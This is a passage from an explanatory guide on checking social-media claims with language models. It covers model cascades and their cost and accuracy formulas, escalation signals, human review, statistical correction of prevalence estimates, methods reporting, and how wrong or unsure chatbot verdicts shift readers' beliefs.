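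Conditional verdicts suit claims with vague wording, missing context or disputed definitions. For the emissions claim, the checker can confirm the long-term fall and add that emissions rose in 2018. Conditional verdicts can also handle some conflicts between sources. For example, the claim that tourism exceeds 10% of Kenya's GDP is true on one source's figure and false on another's. When evidence is thin, reinterpreting the claim doesn't help, so the checker should answer "not enough evidence" and name the document that would settle it.

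A model can find a reading that makes almost any claim true. If "closed" could mean "closed on Sundays", the Eastmere post might be true of all twelve libraries. The instructions should allow only readings that an ordinary reader of the original post would recognise. If only one reading is plausible, the checker should give a single verdict. To test whether the model follows the instructions, human labellers can write down the plausible readings of a sample of posts before they see the model's list. The evaluator then counts the readings that the model missed and those that it invented.

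## Escalating uncertain claims to a stronger model

An operator with thousands of posts to check can run a cheap model on all of them and pay for a stronger one only where the cheap model's confidence is low. This is called a *cascade*, and it usually costs far less than running the stronger model on everything. It improves the verdicts only if the stronger model does better on the uncertain claims, and some of those are uncertain because informed people would disagree about them.

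### How a cascade works

1. The cheap model judges every claim and gives each verdict a confidence score.
2. The system accepts every verdict whose score reaches the threshold.
3. It sends the remaining claims to a stronger model, without the cheap model's verdict or reasoning.
4. The stronger model's verdict replaces the cheap model's.

Step 3 hides the cheap model's answer from the stronger model because models tend to shift their answers towards one they have already seen. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites research in which placing a score in a model's instructions moved its judgement towards that score, even when the model was told to ignore it.

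The operator also has to decide whether the stronger model reads the same pages or searches again. In the Eastmere example, the stronger model found two more closed branches because it ran its own search. The cheap model might have found them too if it had searched twice, so a fair test of escalation gives both models the same number of searches.

*GauntletScore* uses a stricter rule. Two cheap models from different providers check each claim, and a slower, more expensive model checks it too unless both cheap models find it supported with high confidence. Even a confident rejection therefore triggers the third check. The system then combines all three answers rather than replacing the first two with the third.

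### Cost and gain

Every claim incurs the price of the cheap model, and the escalated ones also incur the price of the strong model:

cost per claim = cheap model's price + escalated share × strong model's price

On the claims it doesn't escalate, a cascade gives the same verdicts as the cheap model alone. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from the escalated claims:

gain in accuracy = escalated share × (strong model's accuracy − cheap model's accuracy)

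Both accuracies in this formula refer to the escalated claims only, so the models' overall scores can be misleading. Suppose a cheap model judges 1,000 claims and gets 800 right, while a strong model would get 850 right. The operator escalates 200 claims:

| Which 200 claims | Cheap model right | Strong model right | Gain | Cascade right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident, hard but with clear answers | 100 | 130 | 30 | 830 |
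| Least confident, mostly ambiguous | 100 | 105 | 5 | 805 |
| Chosen at random | 160 | 170 | 10 | 810 |

When the claims have clear answers, escalation raises accuracy by 0.20 × (65% − 50%), or three percentage points. When they are ambiguous, it raises accuracy by half a point, which is less than escalating 200 claims at random would. The strong model would still get 50 more of the 1,000 claims right than the cheap model, but 45 of those are among the 800 on which the cheap model was confident, so they are never escalated.

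If the cheap model costs $1 per thousand claims and the strong one $20, escalating 20% of claims brings the total to $1 + 0.20 × $20 = $5. The extra $4 buys 30 more correct verdicts if the claims have clear answers, at about 13 cents each, but only five if they are ambiguous, at 80 cents each. Running only the strong model would cost $19 more than running only the cheap one and add 50 correct verdicts, at 38 cents each.

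Web search reduces the saving. At Kale's figure of about one cent per question, search adds $10 per thousand claims to the price of each model. The cascade then costs $11 + 0.20 × $30 = $17 per thousand claims, compared with $30 for the strong model alone. The saving falls from 75% to 43%, or to 50% if the strong model reuses the pages that the cheap model found.

The gain is also a net figure. A strong model that gets 130 of the 200 claims right might have corrected 50 wrong verdicts and made 20 right ones wrong. Operators should count both, because a new error can do more harm than a correction does good, for example if it labels a true post false.

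Bouchard (2026) shows in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that, at the best threshold for a cascade of two models, the second check improves accuracy on claims right at the threshold just enough to justify its price. If an operator values an additional right verdict at 50 cents and the strong model costs 2 cents per claim, escalation is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right verdict by at least four percentage points.

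### Escalation on social-media posts

The vaccine study by Wack and colleagues used a cascade on real posts. GPT-4.1 mini extracted 4,765 factual claims from 2,169 of the 2,250 posts. GPT-5 then rechecked the claims on which GPT-4.1 had low confidence or had answered "uncertain". The pipeline labelled 72.4% of the posts false, 16.9% true and 7.2% uncertain, and found no factual claim in the rest.

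The paper doesn't report the confidence threshold, how many claims went to GPT-5 or how many verdicts changed. It also has no human labels to check whether the changes were improvements. The study shows that a cascade can process thousands of posts, but it gives no evidence that escalation made the verdicts more accurate.

Wack and Warren got something close to a second opinion by having Perplexity's model check 600 cases without access to Grok's answers. Where it reached a definite verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. It also reached definite verdicts on most of the posts that Grok had called mixed, but nobody compared Perplexity's verdicts with fact-checkers'.

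The evidence that escalation improves verdicts on posts is indirect, because the models tested either received evidence about the claims instead of searching for it or answered questions unrelated to social media.

### A cascade on 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef also combined the cheap model Jev with GPT-6 Astra in a cascade. They tested it on the same 495 claims as before, with a document supplied for each, so neither model had to search. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting supported claims and rejecting unsupported ones, and equal weight to each of the 11 datasets in the sample:

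| System | Claims sent to Astra | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | None | 73.27% | 23.23% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 29.9% | 74.10% | 19.22% | $2.92 |
| Random escalation | 30.9% | 73.36% | – | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | All | 73.83% | 14.14% | $8.93 |
| Escalating exactly Jev's errors | 20.2% | 82.91% | 12.12% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost a third as much as Astra alone. It was 0.27 points more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −3.85 to +4.15 points). Escalating claims at random saved slightly more money, and its accuracy was also statistically indistinguishable from Astra's. The saving therefore came from sending Astra fewer claims, regardless of which ones were sent. Choosing claims by confidence was more accurate than choosing at random at all six escalation rates tested,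 by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The cascade looks worse when compared with Jev alone. It cost 61 times as much and was 0.83 points more accurate, and the interval for that difference again includes zero.

The gain was small partly because Astra was hardly stronger than Jev on these claims. Jev was right on 395 and Astra on 388. Astra was right on 34 of the 100 claims that Jev got wrong, but wrong on 41 that Jev got right. Choosing the better verdict on every claim would have given 429 correct verdicts, but Jev's confidence did not predict its errors well enough to do that. Astra also did little reasoning in this set-up, and none on 407 of the claims. A higher reasoning setting raised its balanced accuracy only to 74.11%, though the prompt still told it not to write out any reasoning.

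The cascade also passed 19.22% of the unsupported claims, 5.08 points more than Astra did, because it kept Jev's mistaken approvals whenever Jev was confident. The equivalent error in fact-checking is calling a false post true. The difference was borderline significant after Do Rosario and Atef corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.057). Sending 64.8% of the claims to Astra reduced the number of unsupported claims passed to 27 of 198, compared with 28 for Astra alone, and still cost less, at $6.43.

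Do Rosario and Atef also measured how much a cascade's results improve when researchers choose the threshold on the same claims they use for the test. The cascade then appeared to reach 75.82% accuracy at a cost of $1.62. It reached 74.10% at $2.92 when they chose the threshold on some of the claims and scored the cascade on the others. Tuning on the test data therefore overstated the cascade's accuracy by 1.72 points and understated its cost by 45%.

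A separate tuning set of 495 claims was too small to find the best threshold. When Do Rosario and Atef repeated the choice 1,000 times on different subsets, the choice was 0.80 in 669 runs and the highest available threshold in 253. A threshold of 0.80 escalates 17.2% of the claims and the highest one escalates 64.8%, so an operator's escalation costs could almost quadruple depending on which claims were in the tuning set.

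Both authors work at CustomGPT.ai, which sells a product that includes claim verification, so the company has a commercial interest in cheap checking. They have released their predictions and code, and most of their findings are unfavorable to the cascade.

### The same two models on harder judgements

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from the same pair of models. The task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. In a live run on 510 of the pairs, the median decision took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 for Astra.

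The gain formula helps explain the difference between the two studies. Over 4,850 judgements, Li and colleagues compared the models above and below a confidence of 0.9:

| Jev's confidence | Judgements | Jev right | Astra right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Escalating every judgement on which Jev's confidence was below 0.9 to Astra would gain about 1.7 points (0.228 × 7.3). Keeping Jev's judgements on the rest would lose almost nothing, because the two models were equally good there.

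Astra's advantage over Jev was largest where a model had to work out the answer. On logic puzzles, Astra was right 95.9% of the time and Jev 68.4%. When the task was to read some evidence and decide whether an answer agreed with it, Astra led by only 88.4% to 87.3%. Much of fact-checking is reading of this kind, but checking the Eastmere post also requires combining three sources and calculating a fraction. A stronger model probably helps more with claims like that than with a claim that one page plainly confirms or contradicts.

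Li and colleagues also found that Jev's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. Jev was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs it judged with high confidence in this condition, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. A cascade would have accepted all of those errors. A long, polished web page with false information might mislead a cheap fact-checker in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

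On 200 free-text answers that came without evidence, Jev matched the human labels 53.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 56.0%, both close to guessing. Their average confidence was 91% and 96%, respectively. A cascade would have escalated few of these answers, and escalating them would have gained almost nothing.

Li and colleagues' method for choosing a threshold needs only about 100 labelled examples. The operator picks a threshold for which even the low end of the confidence interval is acceptable, rather than the one that scores best on the examples. In their simulations, this reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. They also tried it on 570 new pairs from two harder kinds of task, on which Jev was 14 points less accurate than Astra. With the cheaper model this weak, the cautious threshold escalated 74% of the pairs. The cascade matched Astra's accuracy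 exactly but cut the cost by only a quarter.

### When the larger model does worse

A larger model does not always check claims more accurately. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested several models on the same 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with a fixed set of evidence, so differences in searching could not affect the results. The evidence mixed the annotators' findings with passages about other claims. Of the claims, 105 were supported, 105 were refuted, 45 had too little evidence and 45 had conflicting evidence.

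| Method | Right, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Definite verdicts that were right | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 9 billion numbers | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen, 27 billion numbers | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma, 31 billion numbers | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Five votes by the 9-billion Qwen | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |

The larger Qwen model corrected 20 of the smaller one's errors but got 50 claims wrong that the smaller one had right. It did worse because it too often answered "not enough information", which it did on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model. It recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72. On the claim about the men who threw bacon at a mosque, for instance, it required more proof than the annotators did. When it did give a definite verdict, it was right slightly more often than the smaller model.

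The set-up may have put the larger models at a disadvantage. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller Qwen model, switched off reasoning and compressed all the models to fit on one machine. Stating in the prompt how much evidence is enough might have closed the gap. The larger model also judged all 300 claims, whereas in a cascade it would be given only the uncertain ones.

When the researchers removed the annotators' findings and left only the passages about other claims, the smaller Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one on 21. The larger model's caution could be an advantage if a cascade escalates mostly claims with thin evidence, but it will turn right verdicts into "not enough information" if the evidence is good but indirectly worded.

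An operator can limit that damage by replacing the first model's verdict only when the second check reaches a definite one. The study tested this with a procedure called a Tribunal. Two model roles quote evidence for or against the claim, and a third reads each quotation without being told which side it is meant to support. A program then works out a verdict from the quotations that pass this check. If none pass, it abstains and the original verdict stands. The Tribunal raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 186 to 195 and the larger one's from 156 to between 176 and 186, depending on which models filled the roles. It also overturned about four or five of every 100 correct verdicts.

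Keeping the cheap model's verdict is risky if it was a guess, such as one made with 50% confidence, and the stronger model finds too little evidence. A fact-checking system would do better to abstain or pass the claim on.

The Tribunal helped most when its errors differed from those of the model it was correcting, and choosing a model from another company didn't ensure that. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma had an error overlap of 0.78, while the two Qwen models had an overlap of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means that two models fail together only as often as their accuracy predicts and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same claims. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicts how much it will add, so operators should choose the second model by testing it on claims like their own.

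### Finding the claims a stronger model can fix

A confidence score can be good at finding the cheaper model's errors but still be a poor guide to escalation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that escalation helps mainly with questions of medium difficulty, because both models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. A score that tracks difficulty will send the hardest questions first, and the extra money spent on those won't improve the answers.

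Bouchard expresses this as a formula. Take a cascade of two models and average its advantage over random escalation across every possible escalated share, from none of the claims to all of them. The result is:

average advantage = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the overall accuracies of the cheap and strong models. AUROC₁ measures how well the cheap model's confidence score separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score does this for the strong model's verdicts. An operator wants a high AUROC₁ and a low AUROC₂, so that low confidence marks claims that only the cheap model gets wrong.

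With the accuracies of 80% and 85% from the worked example and an AUROC₁ of 0.80, the first term of the formula is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.048. If AUROC₂ is 0.60, the second term is 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.013, and subtracting it leaves an average advantage of 3.5 percentage points. If AUROC₂ is also 0.80, the advantage falls to one point, even though the cheap model's score identifies that model's errors equally well in both cases.

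Bouchard confirmed the effect with simulated scores, holding AUROC₁ at 0.90 while making the scores depend increasingly on difficulties shared by all the models. The advantage over random escalation fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on general-knowledge questions. On maths problems it fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than escalating at random. Ambiguous claims probably have a similar effect, because the wording or evidence that lowers a cheap model's confidence also makes it harder for a strong model to match the reference label.

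Bouchard's results with real scores are more encouraging. He tested eight models on maths, programming and three sets of factual questions. Cascades of two models were between 2.1 and 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. One escalation step is usually enough, at least when every step uses the same kind of score. All the questions had definite answers, so the gains may not carry over to disputed posts.

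Before calling the stronger model, a system can also try to predict whether it will do well. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) combines signals from inside the small model with a forecast of the large model's confidence. This reduced escalations by up to 42.5% compared with using only the small model's highest probability. The method needs access to the small model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial models, and the researchers tested it only on pairs of models from the same series.

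### Checks before relying on a cascade

Pishehvar and colleagues describe several ways in which an escalation signal can look better than it is. They asked a small model the same question several times and used how much its answers differed in meaning as the signal. On school maths problems it worked well, detecting the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87. Using it to choose which questions to escalate was up to nine points more accurate than escalating at random for the same cost.

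The signal also did well on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in each problem did equally well without a model. A fact-checking operator can make the same comparison, since a confidence score is worth paying for only if it beats a free rule such as "escalate every verdict in the middle of the scale". In Lenz's study, a verdict of "Mostly True" was by itself a strong sign that other models would disagree.

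Repeated runs are expensive as an escalation signal because the system needs them for every claim, including those it doesn't escalate. If the cheap model runs *k* times and the system escalates a share *r* of the claims, the cascade is cheaper than using the strong model on everything only if:

strong model's price / cheap model's price > k / (1 − r)

If the cheap model runs ten times per claim and 30% of claims are escalated, escalation saves money over using the strong model for every claim only when a strong-model run costs more than 14 times as much as a cheap one. With five runs, the threshold is about seven times. If each run includes its own web search, the search fees lower the ratio between the two prices, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

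Pishehvar and colleagues also recommend checking how much accuracy a perfect choice between the two models could add over the strong model alone. This gain equals the share of claims that the cheap model gets right and the strong model gets wrong, which was 8.3% (41 of 495) in Do Rosario and Atef's test. If the share is close to zero, a cascade can save money but can't beat the strong model's accuracy.

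The most direct check is to take a sample of escalated claims with known answers, run both models and count the repairs and damages. The 95% margin of error on the gain is roughly:

1.96 × √(repairs + damages − gain² / claims in the sample)

If escalating 200 claims produces 50 repairs and 20 damages, the net gain is 30, give or take 16. With 35 repairs and 30 damages, the net gain is 5, give or take 16, so the operator couldn't tell whether escalation was helping or hurting. Detecting small gains takes several hundred labelled claims from below the threshold. The operator should also run the same comparison on a random sample of all claims, because much of the strong model's advantage may be on claims where the cheap model is confident.

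### Deeper search, repeated votes or a person

A stronger model is most useful when the evidence is available but hard to interpret. If the deciding page is missing, another search may help more. Pishehvar and colleagues saw a similar problem when neither the small model nor the large one could correctly answer questions about obscure people and things, so escalation was the wrong response. Claims about a small town's libraries are likely to be similar.

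*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* describes a system that runs a search on doubtful claims instead of sending them to a larger model. When the model gives a decisive verdict but conflicting reasons, the system bases its queries on the sharpest contradiction between those reasons. For the Eastmere post, that might be whether six branches have closed or only four, which would make a more useful query than the original claim.

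Searching again without a specific target may achieve nothing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports an earlier test in which the smaller Qwen model judged 100 claims using archived web pages and got 50 right. After one further search and a second verdict, it was right on the same 50 claims, while the median time per claim had risen from 38 seconds to 104.

Voting over repeated verdicts helps when they vary by chance, but it can't fix a consistent mistake. In the study with fixed evidence, the smaller model voted five times, with the passages in a different order each time. This corrected 17 wrong verdicts and made seven right ones wrong, a gain of 3.3 points (interval 0.3 to 6.7), and took about five times the computing. In the earlier test, a vote over eight verdicts was right on 48 claims out of 100, two fewer than a single verdict. Voting is easy to add because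 it needs no second model.

People are the most expensive option, so they should review only the claims that the other checks leave unresolved. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) uses two thresholds to decide when to escalate. A small statistical model, fitted on 100 labelled examples, estimates the chance that an answer is right and how uncertain that estimate is. The system returns the cheap model's answer only if the chance is high enough and the uncertainty is low enough. It turns to a larger model when the chance is too low, and can abstain and leave the decision to a person when the uncertainty is too high.

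A person, unlike a stronger model, has the authority to decide what standard applies to an ambiguous claim. Once an editor has ruled that a library shut for years of repairs counts as closed, the operator can add that rule to the instructions, and the cheap model can apply it to similar claims. A person's verdict on a single claim is less conclusive. In Li and colleagues' study, a member of the research team examined 69 difficult items on which Jev and Astra disagreed, without knowing which model had given which answer. The reviewer sided with Astra on 57 and with Jev on one, and could not decide on the other 11.

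Human reviewers should judge the claim before they see either model's verdict, for the same reason that the stronger model should. They also need to be assigned claims, because volunteers would be free to skip the hardest ones. Among the vaccine posts that Wack and colleagues studied, 9.3% of those that seemed easiest to check received a public Community Note, compared with 5.0% of those that seemed hardest. Volunteers wrote just as many notes for the hard posts, but the leading note received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each one-point increase in difficulty on a five-point scale. Wack and colleagues suggest that platforms send plausible claims to professional fact-checkers if their notes haven't attracted enough ratings within a set time.

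## Reporting the results as statistics or to readers

A researcher who runs a checker over thousands of posts usually wants to report one number, such as the share of posts that are false. Errors in individual verdicts can make that number very inaccurate, and checking more posts doesn't correct it.

### How wrong verdicts distort a percentage

Take again a checker that correctly labels 95% of false claims but only 70% of true ones. The share it reports as false depends on the mix:

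| Claims that are false | Claims the checker calls false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% |

The checker's false alarms and misses cancel out only when about 86% of the claims are false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. If a checker wrongly flags a share *w* of true claims and misses a share *m* of false ones, the share of claims it reports as false is too high when the real share is below w / (w + m) and too low when it is above. Here *w* is 0.30 and *m* is 0.05, so that point is 0.30 / 0.35.

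The distortion is worst when falsehoods are rare. If 2% of posts are false, a checker that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the true posts will report that 6.7% are false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) shows that false alarms cause most of the error in such cases. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of homelessness in 9.7% of 2,977 UK police logs. After people reviewed some of the model's labels and the researchers corrected for its errors, the estimate fell to 2.9%. The estimate for mental ill health, a more common category, fell only from 29.4% to 22.9%.

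### How much of what people doubt is true

Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people on X question accurate posts. They collected a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". After dropping deleted posts and replies within conversations, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined.

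Grok answered requests about 24,439 of the posts. It judged 40.0% of them true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge 2.1%. The main published figure, 51.4% true, leaves out the mixed and declined posts. Other ways of counting give other figures:

| What the share counts | True |
|---|---|
| Posts with a true or false verdict | 51.4% |
| The same, sincere requests only | 53.2% |
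| Requests with a true or false verdict | 46.9% |
| All posts with an answer | 40.0% |

The share judged true is lower for requests than for posts because people asked more often about the posts that Grok judged false. Among posts with a true or false verdict, this share varied little by topic, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. Only 8% of verdicts in professional fact-checks from 39 organisations were "true".

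X also displayed Community Notes more often on posts that Grok judged false (7.0%) than on posts it judged true (1.6%). X could not display any of the 2,981 notes that contributors wrote to vouch for questioned posts. In 57.3% of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true, contributors called the central claim false, so either Grok or the note was probably wrong. In another 37.4%, they did not dispute the central claim but objected to framing, missing context, outdated information or a detail.

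The mixed verdicts are the least certain part of these results, because most of the disagreements in coding Grok's replies involved that label. Of the same 100 replies, one human coder labeled 14 mixed, the other 19, and Claude 21. Among the replies they coded as true or false, both human coders also labeled a higher share true than Claude did (about 61% compared with 56%), so the 51.4% figure may be slightly too low.

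### Correcting the share with a second opinion

A researcher can correct a reported share by having a reference, ideally a group of fact-checkers, judge a sample of the same posts. Let *p* be the raw share judged true, *a_T* the share of "true" verdicts that the reference confirms, and *a_F* the share of "false" verdicts that it confirms:

corrected share true = p·a_T + (1 − p)(1 − a_F)

The first term keeps the confirmed "true" verdicts, and the second adds the "false" verdicts that the reference overturned. Wack and Warren applied this to requests, using the rates at which Perplexity's model had confirmed Grok's verdicts (84.2% for "true" and 79.8% for "false"):

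0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202 = 0.395 + 0.107 = 0.502

The correction subtracts 7.4 percentage points and adds 10.7, which raises the estimated share of requests about accurate posts from 46.9% to 50.2%. The 95% interval runs from 46.3% to 54.3%, so the true share could be above or below half.

The formula treats Perplexity's verdicts as the truth, so it counts a mistake that both models make as a confirmation. If fact-checkers overturned another 10% of Grok's "true" verdicts, all confirmed by Perplexity, the corrected share would be 45.5%. That is outside the interval, which accounts only for sampling error. The two rates also leave out 45 of the 400 "true" and "false" verdicts, because Perplexity could not settle those posts or called them mixed. Depending on the correct verdicts for those posts, the corrected share could be anywhere from 44.5% to 55.7%, even if Perplexity was right about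 all the others.

The same method can include a third label. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) does this with human labels. The researchers compared junior annotators' first labels with the labels agreed after a senior colleague's review in a three-by-three table, then used it to estimate how a review would have changed the labels on posts that only juniors had seen. Adjusting Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts in the same way, with Perplexity's results as the reference, gives 47% of answered posts accurate, 39% inaccurate and 12% mixed or unsettled, with 2% declined. The reference is still a model, but the total now includes the doubtful posts.

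### When the checked claims come from somewhere else

The confirmation rates *a_T* and *a_F* depend on the mix of true and false claims, so researchers can't safely borrow them from another collection. On a set that is half true, a reference would confirm 93% of the "true" verdicts from the checker in the first table and 76% of its "false" ones. If the same checker judges a new set in which only 10% of claims are true, it labels 11.5% of the claims true. Adjusting that figure with the borrowed rates raises it to 32%, much further from the actual 10%.

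Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, a method from 1978 that uses the checker's accuracy on true and false claims:

corrected share true = (p + q_F − 1) / (q_T + q_F − 1)

Here *q_T* is the share of true claims that the checker labels true, and *q_F* is the share of false claims that it labels false. For the new set, this gives (0.115 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, the correct figure. The method assumes that the checker is equally accurate on both sets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that the correction will be off if, for instance, widely seen posts are harder to judge. The correction is also unstable for a weak checker, because the denominator is then close to zero.

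Accuracy alone isn't enough for such a correction, as a validation by Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Request a Note* shows. They had GPT-4.1 rate how misleading 98,685 posts on X were, from 0 to 1, using a prompt that did not mention web search. They then ran the same prompt on 1,065 statements rated by PolitiFact, 1,016 of them false or mostly false and 49 true or mostly true. With a cutoff of 0.5, GPT-4.1 matched PolitiFact on 80.1% of the statements, whereas labelling every statement false would have matched on 95%.

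GPT-4.1 got 80.0% of the false statements right and 81.6% of the true ones. Even so, counting its verdicts would have put the false share of this collection at 77%, when the real figure was 95%. With only 49 true statements in the test, *q_T*, the share of true statements that the model gets right, could be anywhere between about 71% and 92%. If GPT-4.1 called 40% of a new collection false, the corrected share would be 35%, but the uncertainty in *q_T* alone means it could be anywhere from 21% to 45%. The test also excluded the 255 statements that PolitiFact had rated neither mostly true nor mostly false, which were probably the hardest.

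Human labels alone may be enough to estimate a single percentage. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines verdicts from three cheap models with human labels to estimate how many headlines are misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, while the next-best method needed 742. Its intervals stay valid even if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks precise enough. A researcher who fixes the sample size in advance can get the same width by having people label about 380 randomly chosen headlines. A model is more useful when a study needs a verdict on every post or compares many small groups.

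### Scoring claims from 0 to 100

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) scored the accuracy of claims instead of labelling them. They had language models argue about politics with people in the UK, in experiments with 76,977 participants. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' arguments. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

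Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the messages. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's scores, so the model ranked messages much as they did. The correlation supports the 81% less strongly, because if the model had scored everything ten points too high, the correlation would be the same but more claims would have passed 50. The researchers had also chosen messages spread evenly from inaccurate to accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than among the mostly accurate messages in the full collection.

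All 198 messages came from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the study compared many models. It found that a March 2025 version made accurate claims 12.5 points less often. The checker could have caused part of that gap if it had more trouble verifying the newer version's claims. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using one set of human-checked examples for several models, because the checker's error rates may differ between models. The cutoff at 50 matters less here, because the comparisons were similar when Hackenburg and colleagues used average scores.

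### What a methods section should state

Readers can judge or correct a study's figures only if they know how the researchers produced them. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research that *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, calls for separate entries when models do different jobs. That would cover a pipeline in which one model extracts claims and two others judge them. The checklist also calls for exact versions instead of labels like "GPT-4". *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) lists only "gpt-4o" for that item, with no version date, although OpenAI has released several versions under that name.

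For fact-checking with search, a methods section should state:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, dates of use and access route, for each job |
| Search | Tool, depth or number of pages, date limits and blocked sites |
| Prompt | Full wording, verdict labels, number of runs and settings for randomness |
| Threshold | The confidence cut-off and the claims used to choose it |
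| Escalation | Share of claims escalated, and how many verdicts changed in each direction |
| Abstentions | How many, and whether the results drop them or count them as errors |
| Human validation | Number of claims, how the researchers chose them, who labelled them, how often the labellers agreed, and a full table of model labels against human labels |
| Result | Raw and corrected shares, the formula, and which kinds of uncertainty the interval covers |

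For long projects, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends labeling a fixed set of test items at the start and again whenever the model changes. The full table of labels matters most for statistics, because other researchers can use it to calculate both corrections.

### Readers follow wrong verdicts too

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a statistic, but someone who reads a single wrong verdict is misinformed. Grok's and Perplexity's fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate in Renault and colleagues' survey experiment, but other experiments show the effects of wrong or unsure verdicts.

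He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, question a chatbot about each one, and rate it again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-leaning views, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Participants used both in the first study and chose one in the second. The average changes in trust were:

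| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict raised it. The chatbot's politics made little difference. In the first study, participants gained less trust in a true headline if both the headline and the chatbot seemed far from their own views, but this did not happen with false headlines. Disliking a chatbot's politics therefore gives people little protection against its errors. These chatbots judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, helped by an instruction to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

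An older experiment found that an unsure verdict had a worse effect. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true, some with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. That early model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two unsure. It labelled three of the 20 true headlines true, four false and 13 unsure. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts the model's accuracy at 52% by counting "unsure" as wrong. The model was right on 84% of the 25 headlines it labelled true or false.

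ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well participants told true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by people improved it by 18 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it was 9 points higher than among people who saw no fact-check. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it was 13 points lower. The 9-point rise is based on only two headlines. A current model with search would probably have settled many of the headlines ChatGPT was unsure about.

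Differences in wording may explain why "unsure" raised belief in false headlines in this experiment, while "Unverifiable" lowered trust in them in the newer one. ChatGPT's unsure answers often included phrases like "It is possible that", which readers could take as mild support, whereas GPT-5.1 had to begin such answers with "Unverifiable". The experiments also used different headlines and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

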